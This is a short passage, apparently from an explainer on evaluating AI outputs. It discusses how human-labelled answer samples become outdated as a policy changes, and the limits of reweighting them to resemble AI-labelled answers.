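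The sample of human-labelled answers also becomes outdated as the policy changes. Xia and colleagues give more weight to human-labelled answers that resemble the ones the AI labelled. This helps when the two sets contain the same kinds of answers in different proportions. But if none of the human-labelled answers quotes an unnamed expert, for example, reweighting them can't show how people would judge one that does.
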